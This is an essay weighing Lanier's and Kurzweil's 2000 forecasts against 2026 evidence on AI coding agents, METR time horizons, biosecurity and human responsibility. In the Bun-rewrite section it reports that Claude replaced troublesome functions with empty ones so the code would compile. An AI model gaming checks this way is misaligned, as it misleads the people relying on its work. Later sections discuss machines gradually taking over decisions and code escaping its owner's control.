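Together these factors give almost ninefold growth a year. Since they multiply, each factor's share of the growth is calculated from its logarithm. The shares are rough, because the estimates cover somewhat different periods and the figure for algorithms could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3. But cheaper hardware, which is what Moore's law describes, probably accounts for the smallest share.

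Lanier had left room for an unforeseen breakthrough, and the transformer was one. Google researchers published the design in 2017, and most large language models now use it. But once engineers had it, extra computing power did improve quality, as believers in the fifth belief expected. Kurzweil also underestimated how fast this kind of software would improve. He thought programmers' productivity doubled every six years, while Epoch estimates that the efficiency of language-model algorithms doubled every eight months.

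### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Lanier thought that old code becomes ever more expensive to change. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one programmer, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to rewrite a program of 535,496 lines in eleven days in May 2026. He translated Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript code that he created in 2021, from the language Zig into Rust. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot to do so, or released the same memory twice, which made Bun leak memory or crash. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes such faults. Sumner had an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5.

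He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other copies of Claude then worked out when the program should release the memory behind each field of its data structures. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies at a time translated all 1,448 files. For each change, one copy wrote the code and two others, told to assume the code was wrong, looked for faults.

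None of the first version worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Claude sorted by package and file and fixed one package at a time. The agents then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite of more than a million checks passed on six platforms. The job cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and said his team would never have done it by hand.

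The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One shows how brittle the new code still was. Zig has a safety check that runs in every version of the program, but the Rust check that looks almost the same is left out of the version users receive. The translation had put a necessary step inside the Rust check, so the step ran on the developers' machines but not in the released program. This fault is a good example of the relationship between source code and what a program does, which Lanier called "chaotic" in the Sun interview, as quoted in Noise Between Stations' *Lanier Interview*.

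There is some evidence from outside Anthropic that the new version works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the rewrite was already in wide use. Prisma, which runs its customers' programs on Bun, reported that a memory leak and a recurring deadlock in its database connections had disappeared.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, was less impressed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asked why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough to approve a million new lines that nobody had reviewed. Sumner had read a lot of the code himself and relied on Claude's reviewers for the rest. The Rust compiler also checks for many of the memory faults that the tests had missed, which answers part of Kelley's objection, but it cannot check whether a program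 does what its users want. Kelley also attributed the gain in speed and much of the reduction in file size to techniques that Bun's developers could have used in Zig.

Mitchell Hashimoto, another programmer, drew a conclusion that contradicts Lanier more directly. In a comment that Willison quoted, he wrote that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" but increasingly are not, since Bun's developers could now move to almost any language in a week or two. But they could change the language that quickly because everything else stayed the same. The tests were in a different language from the program, so they still applied, and the agents' task was to reproduce the old behaviour. Version 1.4, the first in Rust, came out on 20 August 2026, and Bun (2026) advertised that it passed 1,517 more tests from Node.js, an older program that Bun imitates. Lanier was worried about designs such as the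 computer file, and an agent that copies behaviour exactly will preserve those too.

The rewrite counts more clearly against another of his claims. In his magazine column, Lanier wrote that changing a piece of code gives such random results that engineers generally "cannot use code itself as a tool for learning about code". But the compiler's 16,000 error messages, and later the failing tests, showed the agents where the faults were. People had always had such messages, but had found working through them too tedious and expensive for a job this large.

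### More code, few more releases

Bun had an unusually thorough test suite and an owner that makes AI models. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied a more ordinary group, over 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers and counted their "commits", the changes a programmer saves to a project. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

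LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports a steeper decline from the same research, with 741% more lines of code leading to 65% more proposed changes and 20% more releases. By either figure for releases, most of the gain is lost before it reaches users. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They explain this with a "weak-link hypothesis". A release needs human work as well as code, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. If the two count equally to begin with, the standard formula for output at this elasticity is:

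output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the AI's effort and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Raising A to 2.8, a gain of 180%, while H stays the same raises output by 24%. Even if A grew without limit, output would never rise by more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows how an enormous increase in code can produce a modest increase in software. Lanier described the same effect in 2000, when the slow connection to his laptop's disk wasted the speed of its processor. In 2026, the slow part is mostly people.

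Much AI-written code also doesn't last as long as code written by people. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros et al., 2026) compared code by agents and by people in open-source projects over time and found more "churn" in the agents' code, meaning that developers changed or removed more of it. Agents may write worse code, they may work on parts of a program that change often, or developers may discard code more readily when it takes little effort to write. The number of lines written is therefore a poor measure of progress. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) notes Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, but this figure doesn't measure how much more useful software Anthropic produced.

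### Bending, breaking and failing quietly

Lanier wanted software that bends before it breaks, and neural networks behave this way when their internal numbers are changed slightly. Engineers routinely store the numbers in a large model at a fraction of their original precision, and the model works almost as well. Small changes to the input can affect the output more abruptly. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network that had recognised the originals gave confident wrong answers for the altered versions.

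Learned systems can also fail without any sign of trouble. An ordinary program that crashes at least shows its user that something is wrong, but a language model that doesn't know an answer may produce a fluent and false one. Sumner saw similar failures in the Bun rewrite. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty ones. In another case, Claude wrote code that gave a block of memory to a library for later use and then released it immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but one of the copies of Claude reviewing it caught the fault. Lanier had expected something like this. In 2003 he wrote that the most important thing to notice about pattern-guessing software was that it makes different kinds of errors, though he hoped they would be small.

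Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer, because they build up over many steps. METR estimated in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 50% of software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, and 80% of those that take about half an hour. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To raise that to 99%, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time, unless it can find and correct its own mistakes. Sumner's agents could do that because the compiler and tests kept reporting their mistakes, so the learned software became dependable with help from the kind of rigid software that Lanier disliked.

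### A planet of helpdesks

In 2000 Lanier wrote that if Moore's law held for another twenty or thirty years and software stayed mediocre, maintaining the world's computers would occupy almost everyone alive, on "a planet of helpdesks". He had argued elsewhere that this would be a good thing because it would achieve the socialist dream of full employment by capitalist means.

The thirty years are nearly over, and the forecast has failed by a wide margin. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about five million people in computer and mathematical occupations in 2023, roughly 3% of American employees, and fewer than a million of them worked in computer support. These figures leave out the time everyone else spends on updates, passwords and frozen screens, but that is a small part of most people's work.

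The more recent danger is that helpdesks will need fewer people. Customer service and programming are among the jobs most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update to their payroll research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Other causes may have contributed. At Bun, AI already does some of the maintenance that Lanier expected to keep the human race busy. A program feeds unusual input to Bun's code around the clock and sends any faults it finds to Claude, which proposes repairs. People still review the repairs, and if Demirer and colleagues are right about weak links, more workers would help most with this reviewing.

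### Biological data in bubbles

Lanier also expected biotechnology to have decades of expensive software trouble. Tired researchers would carry data between "isolated developmental bubbles" until someone learned to make software that could do it.

Lanier overlooked some large exceptions. Biologists had shared protein structures through the Protein Data Bank since 1971 and genetic sequences through GenBank since 1982. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the structures in the Protein Data Bank, and in 2020 the program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. By 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Learned software made rapid progress where biologists had agreed on a common format and collected data over fifty years.

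Much other biological and medical data is still stored in formats that only one laboratory or hospital uses. A language model can now read an unfamiliar table and write a program to convert it, so the bridging software that Lanier placed in a "fabled future" partly exists. But a wrong conversion may look as tidy as a correct one, so a researcher who doesn't check it may never notice the error.

### Immortality for the rich and the price of AI

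Lanier feared the gap between rich and poor more than he feared robots. He thought the very rich might become almost a separate species, for example by becoming nearly immortal. He expected the quality of software to limit what anyone could do to the body, so near-immortality would be cheap if software improved a great deal and expensive if it stayed bad.

Nobody can yet buy near-immortality, so only Lanier's reasoning can be tested. Biotechnology since 2000 supports part of it. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and around $500 in 2022. Kurzweil had cited the genome in his reply as an example of scientists underestimating progress, because biochemists who had spent a year on a ten-thousandth of it could not believe that anyone would finish in fifteen years. Changing genes safely has remained extremely expensive,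 as Lanier predicted. Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that American regulators approved in 2023, had a list price of $2.2 million. But that price mostly reflects clinical trials, manufacturing for each patient and the company's pricing power, and better software would remove only part of it.

Kurzweil replied that the rich had always had opportunities that others lacked, and that exponential improvement soon makes technologies almost free. He pointed to all the good, free information on the web that had not existed a few years before. The price of AI has since moved in the direction he predicted. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching the performance of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI estimated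 in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

These figures describe the price of something that was once the best. The current best can remain expensive and hard to get. Sumner, for example, had a model that the public did not, and his bill would have been $165,000. Lanier granted that everyone might gain, but he feared that those at the top would gain faster than the rest. Falling prices answer that worry only if the advantage of having something first is small or short-lived. That may be true of a chatbot, since last year's model is often good enough, but early access would matter much more for a treatment that added decades to some people's lives before others could afford it.

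### Bad software as protection against plagues

Bill Joy and Lanier both worried about biological weapons. Joy feared that one person could use cheap computing to design an epidemic. Lanier replied that if near-immortality became cheap, "the horrific biological weapons" would too. He therefore called bad software humanity's best insurance, though the same software might make the century a madhouse for the benefit of the super-rich.

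Bad software protects people from attackers only if the attackers depend on it more than their victims do. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows, locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The protection Lanier saw in bad software would not have helped there, because the flaw made the attack possible.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, directly tested whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little experience a series of tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. Some could use language models, and the others had only the Internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the Internet-only group,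 a difference that chance could easily explain. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that the models might have raised success on a typical task by about 40%, with a range from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

Nearly everyone in both groups failed. The language models could answer questions about biology very well, but the participants lacked practice with cells and equipment, which software can't provide. The need for practice would be a longer-lasting protection than the one Lanier relied on, because it does not depend on programs staying poor. But the trial ran in the summer of 2025, so it cannot show how much later models would help.

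Developers' reports on newer models concern more capable attackers. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and an expert team is a different danger from Joy's lone madman. But protection against such a team now depends partly on safeguards that companies add to working software and can weaken or remove.

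## The dispute over extrapolating exponential curves

In his September essay, Lanier accepted that computing power would continue to double but argued that software would not keep up. In the postscript he wrote after hearing Kurzweil speak in Atlanta, he questioned whether anyone could predict the future from such curves.

### Lanier's postscript

Lanier began by distinguishing quantity from quality. Computers were getting bigger and faster, but that did not mean computer science was improving exponentially. He thought science advanced in bursts, and processor speed does not predict when a stalled field will have its next one. Physics had a burst around the start of the twentieth century and had not yet had another, while biology was in the middle of one in 2000.

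Lanier also asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. A pessimist could do the same with space flight, he said, by starting with Sputnik, going on to Apollo and the space shuttle, and ending with the Mars probes that NASA had recently lost. Lanier had heard opponents of NASA's budget argue this way, and he thought their reasoning was worthless but essentially similar to Kurzweil's. Their reasoning would also have led to a wrong forecast, since the number of rockets reaching orbit hit new records in the 2020s.

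Kurzweil's curve for computers measures one thing, calculations per second for a thousand dollars. His broader curve begins with events such as the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared, and ends with modern technology. Because no single unit covers both, this curve can only measure the time between milestones, so its shape depends on what someone counts as a milestone. Almost anyone's list will get crowded towards the present because people know more about the recent past.

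A list like this can also point to a date, which ordinary exponential growth never does. Suppose the gaps between milestones are 80, 40, 20 and 10 years, and keep halving. The gaps add up to 160 years, so every later milestone, however many there are, has to happen less than 160 years after the first.

Lanier's example was moral progress, the one smooth upward curve he wanted to believe in. He listed 1776, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. If the Civil War is dated to 1865, women's suffrage to 1920 and civil rights to 1964, the gaps between the first four are 89, 55 and 44 years, and the other movements came within about a decade. The "circle of empathy" seemed to be heading for a singularity around 1969, when Lanier was nine. He remembered how depressed people were when it did not happen.

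Lanier accepted that exponential growth occurs but thought it was usually local, because evolution sometimes creates conditions in which one thing can grow very fast until it runs out of room. Dinosaurs, for example, got bigger in an arms race. Lanier imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" predicting that its descendants would stand on tiptoe and touch the moon, and later grow as big as the universe. He credited the joke to Mark Twain, who had noticed that the lower Mississippi was getting shorter by over a mile a year and calculated that a million years earlier it must have stuck out over the Gulf of Mexico like a fishing rod.

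Lanier's best example is an exponential trend that continued without producing the predicted result. In 1966 *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 machines would do the work, nobody in America would have to work for a living, and every citizen would get $30,000 to $40,000 a year (roughly $160,000 to $210,000 in 2000 dollars). Productivity did keep growing exponentially, as *Time* had assumed. Lanier suggested several reasons why the rest did not follow, including population growth, unequal wealth, public opposition to nuclear power, a work ethic entrenched by law and habit, and cities built around cars and freeways. Some of these factors also grew exponentially. In India, he wrote, a growing population had absorbed the gains from high-yield farming.

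Kurzweil replied that one magazine's mistake did not discredit all discussion of trends. That is true, but Lanier's point was narrower. *Time* had identified the trend correctly but misjudged how it would affect people's lives, and Kurzweil made the same kind of inference when he went from cheap computing to the singularity.

### Kurzweil's defence of the curves

Kurzweil said that the exponential trends became clearer as he added more machines to his graphs. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from around 1901 gave better value than the devices of 2001. Nobody could name one, but this only shows that the curve goes up. His collection of 49 machines is much better evidence, because they span a century and he could measure them all in the same way. But it is evidence about computing, and adding more computers would not show whether the Cambrian explosion belongs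 on a line with the World Wide Web.

He had a better answer to the dinosaur example. He argued that being bigger doesn't always help an animal, since a smaller one may be more agile, but people always gain from cheaper computing, so there is always a reason to look for the next improvement. This explains why people keep trying to improve computers, but not why they should succeed. People also always gain from cheaper electricity, yet its real price in the United States, after falling for most of the twentieth century, stopped falling around 1970.

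Lanier objected that growth runs into limits, but Kurzweil had already built limits into his theory. He said each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the technology reaches its potential. As engineers approach the limit, they have more reason to look for a replacement, which then starts its own S-curve. When they could not make vacuum tubes any smaller, they moved to transistors, which work on a different principle. Computing had already gone through five such stages, and Kurzweil said dozens of projects were working on a sixth, three-dimensional circuits.

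Five successful changes are real evidence for a sixth, but they don't make it certain, and the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about where it will level off. For example, two quantities could both start at 1 and at first double every year, but have ceilings of a thousand and a million. Under the standard formula for an S-curve, they would reach about 31 and 32 after five years, a difference few measurements would be precise enough to detect. After fifteen years, they would reach about 970 and almost 32,000.

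Kurzweil also limited his claim by writing that it was "specifically the processing and movement of information" that grew exponentially. He thought transport had levelled off because telephones and virtual meetings were meeting much of the need for it. This limit makes his position on computing easier to defend, but it abandons part of his broader claim that technology in general accelerates, and it can be used to excuse any technology that slows down. Air travel kept growing alongside the Internet for decades after 2001, so communication did not replace the need to travel.

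### The hardware date

Lanier had dated Kurzweil's singularity to about a quarter of the way into the century. Kurzweil corrected him, placing it in perhaps 2040 or 2050, when he expected non-biological intelligence to dominate biological intelligence. He expected $1,000 to buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain by 2020, and the software to take until around 2030.

The first date has passed, and whether Kurzweil was right depends on how much computing the brain does. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he estimated 20 million billion calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed several estimation methods and thought a million billion calculations per second was more likely than not to be enough. Anders Sandberg,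 the extropian who had half agreed with Lanier in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered more literal copies of the brain in a 2008 study. Such simulations need more computing as they include more biological detail.

In September 2020 Nvidia launched a graphics card that did about 30 trillion calculations per second for $699. That is about 43 trillion for $1,000, not counting the price of the rest of the computer.

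| Estimate of the brain | Calculations per second | What $1,000 bought in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of his main range | 10¹³ | About four times enough |
| Carlsmith, probably sufficient | 10¹⁵ | One part in 23 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | One part in 470 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, network of firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | One part in 23,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail of each neuron | 10²² | One part in 230 million |

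Judged by his own estimate, Kurzweil missed by a factor of several hundred. If computing power per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated, $1,000 will buy the computing power in his estimate by about 2044. He could repeat the point he made to Lanier, that a simpler method can often do the job of a whole cluster of neurons with much less computing. The low estimates in the table assume something like this, but nobody can yet confirm them because that would require a program that does what a brain does.

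The $1,000 price has also mattered less than he expected, because AI companies spent many millions of dollars on training rather than wait for a cheap computer.

### Ideas that have no date

In March 2002 the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, objected to Kurzweil's setting any date for human-level AI. Edge published his comment with one by the broadcaster Forrest Sawyer in *The Singularity* (Sawyer and McCarthy 2002). McCarthy was sure that human-level AI would come and would revolutionise society, but he thought it needed fundamental new concepts. These might take five years or 500, though he doubted they would take as long as 500. His view was close to Lanier's point about "unforeseen intellectual achievements", though he shared none of Lanier's doubts about AI itself.

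Fehlinger, the extropian who had called Lanier's target "Singularitarian thinking", showed in December 2000 that an exponential curve can't remove such uncertainty. He had read in *Newsweek* that Marvin Minsky expected a computer like HAL, the talking machine in the film *2001*, in four to 400 years. Fehlinger fitted an exponential function to Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Under that function, Minsky's range became 4.6 years to 54 trillion years of progress.

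Fehlinger also applied the curve to the past, where it implied that the forty years up to 2000 had brought 237 years of progress at the 1960 rate. Yet in 1956 the novelist Robert Heinlein had imagined household robots by 1970, and in 2000 nobody could buy one. Fehlinger concluded that 350 years, his rough figure for the progress since Heinlein's novel, "ain't what it's cracked up to be". The example does not refute the curve, because Heinlein may have guessed badly. But it shows that readers learn little from a forecast of 20,000 years of progress in a century, since the number doesn't identify anything people will be able to do.

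McCarthy denied that progress was accelerating. He thought it had changed people's lives faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. In the early 1800s it took an expedition to cross America by land, and by 1869 there was a railway. The telegraph, anaesthesia, the germ theory of disease and electric light in the home all arrived in the same century. He granted the twentieth century antibiotics, television and the computer, but said people would find it much less stressful to do without its inventions for a month than without those of the nineteenth. His test is as subjective as Kurzweil's choice of milestones, and someone with pneumonia might rank antibiotics higher. But his list is equally reasonable and produces a different curve, as Lanier had suspected would happen.

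Kurzweil had a general explanation for doubts like these. In January 2001, MIT's *Technology Review* printed an exchange between him and Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that most people take an "intuitive linear" view, in which the future continues at today's pace, but that history supports an exponential view. He concluded that people tend to overestimate what technology can do in the short term, because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate what it can do in the long term.

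Dertouzos replied that this was half the story. Transistors multiply, but people use them, "and that's where exponential change stops". He asked whether word processors had helped anyone write better than Socrates, Descartes or Lao Tzu. This argument counters the claim that better tools make people wiser, but Kurzweil expected the machines themselves to do the thinking.

Dertouzos's argument about evidence was stronger. Kurzweil had cited, as proof of growing machine intelligence, a system that translated his English speech into German as he talked. Dertouzos's own laboratory had programs that understood spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin on limited topics such as weather or flights, but he refused to call them intelligent. He thought nobody had any basis for saying whether machine intelligence would arrive. Anyone could believe either, he wrote, "as long as we say so".

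### Three doubling times from one table

In 2000, the long-running measures of AI ability each covered a single skill, such as playing chess. METR has since built a broader one. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) proposed the "50% time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% success, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR pays people to do software and research tasks and times them, has each AI model try the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

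METR (2026) published a revised version in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. Its table gives three doubling times for the best models' horizons, each using data from a different start date. The last two columns here are calculated from these doubling times, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes.

| Data start in | Doubling time | Growth in two years | 320 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
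| 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

Assuming a forty-hour week, the forecast for November 2027 is therefore under two weeks of work, about six weeks, or about nine months, depending on the starting date. Each starting date is defensible. The series from 2019 is the longest, but METR had not tested the oldest models in it on the new tasks and used their values from the earlier version. The series from 2024 is closest to current methods of building models, but it contains the fewest models.

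Both sides of the argument in 2000 can find support in METR's time horizon data. The growth looks exponential whichever starting date one chooses, and the doubling time has shortened in recent years, as Kurzweil would predict, since he thought the rate of growth itself increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons of individual models changed a great deal. Kurzweil's claim that more points make a trend clearer also does not hold for its speed, since adding the older models more than doubles the doubling time.

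The measurements are also less reliable at the end of the curve, where forecasts start. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have times from people who actually did them. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting an error in its statistics had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Choices of method change the estimates more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of just under twelve hours, but only seven hours and eleven minutes if METR left out the public tasks. If METR counted every task shorter than fifteen minutes as passed, the horizon fell from twelve hours to nine even though the model's results were better, because the fitted curve became steeper. The trend remained after the correction. Dror Poleg, a writer who tracks the data, gives METR's corrected doubling times as about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023.

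In May METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. All three forecasts in the table are far beyond that limit. METR also explains there that it does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

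In another METR post, one of the original paper's main authors warned against forecasting too precisely from these figures. Changing a single number in a well-known forecasting model, the one that sets how quickly the doublings speed up, could move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050 (METR, 2026). The author still stood by the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months.

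### What the vertical axis measures

Lanier's distinction between quantity and quality applies to this curve too. Going from three minutes to thirty and going from thirty minutes to five hours are both tenfold increases, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the first is much easier for AI. Tasks get only slightly harder as they lengthen from about two minutes to thirty. The best models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the fast growth since 2023 may come from the tasks and not from faster progress in AI. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of heat.

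The problem of choosing points came up again in November 2026, when METR reported on eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before (range 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If it was, some of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

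The result also depends on which models are counted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. He thinks adding unreleased models rules out that reading. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph several ways, with only public models or only one family, and favored an intermediate reading, a jump followed by moderately faster growth. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

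Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do in real research. His main evidence is that OpenAI's internal figures grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026. That is a short period, and his choice of it is open to Lanier's objection too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

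On 20 November, METR released new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress was still exponential on some tasks, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Choosing what is worth testing is closer to the conceptual work whose timing McCarthy thought nobody could predict, and METR has no long series of measurements for it.

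## Whether calling machine succession inevitable removes human responsibility

Lanier objected to the curves partly on moral grounds, because anyone who reads a curve as a timetable leaves out the people who will make decisions along the way. In the manifesto's conclusion, he held that whatever technology brought about would be "the responsibility of individual people who do specific things". His reasons were that treating technology as if it were autonomous is "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", and that there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility".

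Lanier presents two different kinds of claim as if they were one. The first is a causal claim that people who believe technology runs itself stop trying to steer it, so nobody does. The second is about what machine autonomy is. On this view, a machine that seems to act for itself is only a machine whose owner has given up a decision, so no improvement in machines could ever take responsibility away from people.

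Two of Lanier's claims are in tension. He attacked the ideology partly because its prophecy could fulfil itself, which implies that a technology beyond anyone's control is possible and worth fearing. But he dismissed the robots by arguing that a machine's autonomy is only people giving up their decisions, and in that case they can end it at any time by taking those decisions back.

### Three kinds of nanobot

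Lanier applied his view to the fear that "nanobots", robots the size of molecules, might take over. He thought three outcomes were likely. The nanobots might be everywhere but run old software such as Linux. They might evolve only as fast as "natural nanobots", meaning microbes, and so do little for millions of years. Or they might do new things soon but depend on humans. He concluded that humans would be in control in all three cases, "for better or for worse".

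Lanier's list of scenarios leaves out the one Bill Joy feared, in which nanobots soon do new things without human help. Lanier thought he had already ruled it out by arguing that software is brittle and that fast-changing systems cannot change very much. His conclusion about control therefore depends on an empirical claim about software, and anyone who thinks learned software is an exception has to consider Joy's scenario again. If Lanier had treated machine autonomy as human abdication by definition, he would not have needed to ask how fast nanobots evolve.

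Even the listed scenarios don't all leave people in control. Microbes evolve on their own, and people have never controlled them. Old software can also escape its owner's control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the Internet. He had programmed it to install itself one time in seven even on computers that reported already having a copy, which made it multiply far faster than he intended. Thousands of machines became extremely slow. The program did only what its code specified, but within hours Morris could not stop it. A friend posted instructions for stopping it, but the network was so congested that they arrived too late to help much.

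### What Joy thought people could still choose

Joy feared and accepted a forecast of machine succession that Lanier thought impossible, but he was not a fatalist. He asked researchers to give up certain lines of work, which makes sense only if they are able to. He predicted that if the research continued, the machines would follow, and after that nobody could do anything about them. He therefore placed nearly all the responsibility in the period before the machines exist. Lanier thought people would go on making the decisions throughout, so he saw no last moment for stopping and did not advise researchers to stop.

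Joy's article also includes an idea close to Lanier's abdication claim. It comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and murderer known as the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil had quoted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kaczynski thought machines would not need to seize power and people would never deliberately hand it over. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society was too complicated to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide.

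This kind of drift is hard to reconcile with Lanier's "individual people who do specific things". Each step is small and sensible, like borrowing money to improve a credit rating, and nobody takes a large one. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which people may share responsibility for the result but an outsider cannot identify one person who caused it.

### Kurzweil's open story and fixed pace

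Kurzweil denied that he was a fatalist. He wrote that the story of the twenty-first century "has not yet been written" and that he did not think "any particular story is inevitable", only that evolution would keep up its exponential pace. He called technology a double-edged sword that amplifies both the creative and destructive sides of human nature. Nanotechnology and artificial intelligence might end poverty and clean up pollution, but they would also bring new dangers.

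The distinction between pace and story works in some cases. Someone can be sure that cars will get cheaper without knowing what people will use them for. But Kurzweil defined the singularity, for the purposes of this argument, as a time when non-biological intelligence dominates the biological kind, and he derived its date from the pace, so if the pace is fixed, machine dominance is too. He left open whether the result would be good or bad, but Lanier disputed whether it had to happen at all.

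The pace also depends on human choices. Kurzweil explained the curve by saying that engineers look harder for a replacement as a technology nears its limits, and that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more useful. He could reply that nobody can stop millions of people from pursuing their advantage, but that is a political claim that computer prices cannot prove.

Kurzweil ended by seeking agreement. He thought Lanier would accept that "our destiny is in our hands", then added that he regarded "our hands" to include "our technology", as part of a "human-machine civilization". Under that definition, destiny would be in "our" hands even if machines made every decision. The statement therefore doesn't answer Lanier's question about who would be responsible for the decisions.

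Kurzweil included machines in "our" because he expected people to merge with their technology. A person with a memory implant is still a person, who can give reasons and accept blame, so the wider "our" raises little difficulty if people do merge with machines. It is a problem only if machines remain separate from people, as Moravec expected his robots to, and Kurzweil's sentence covers that case too.

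### Dennett's question and Weizenbaum's precedent

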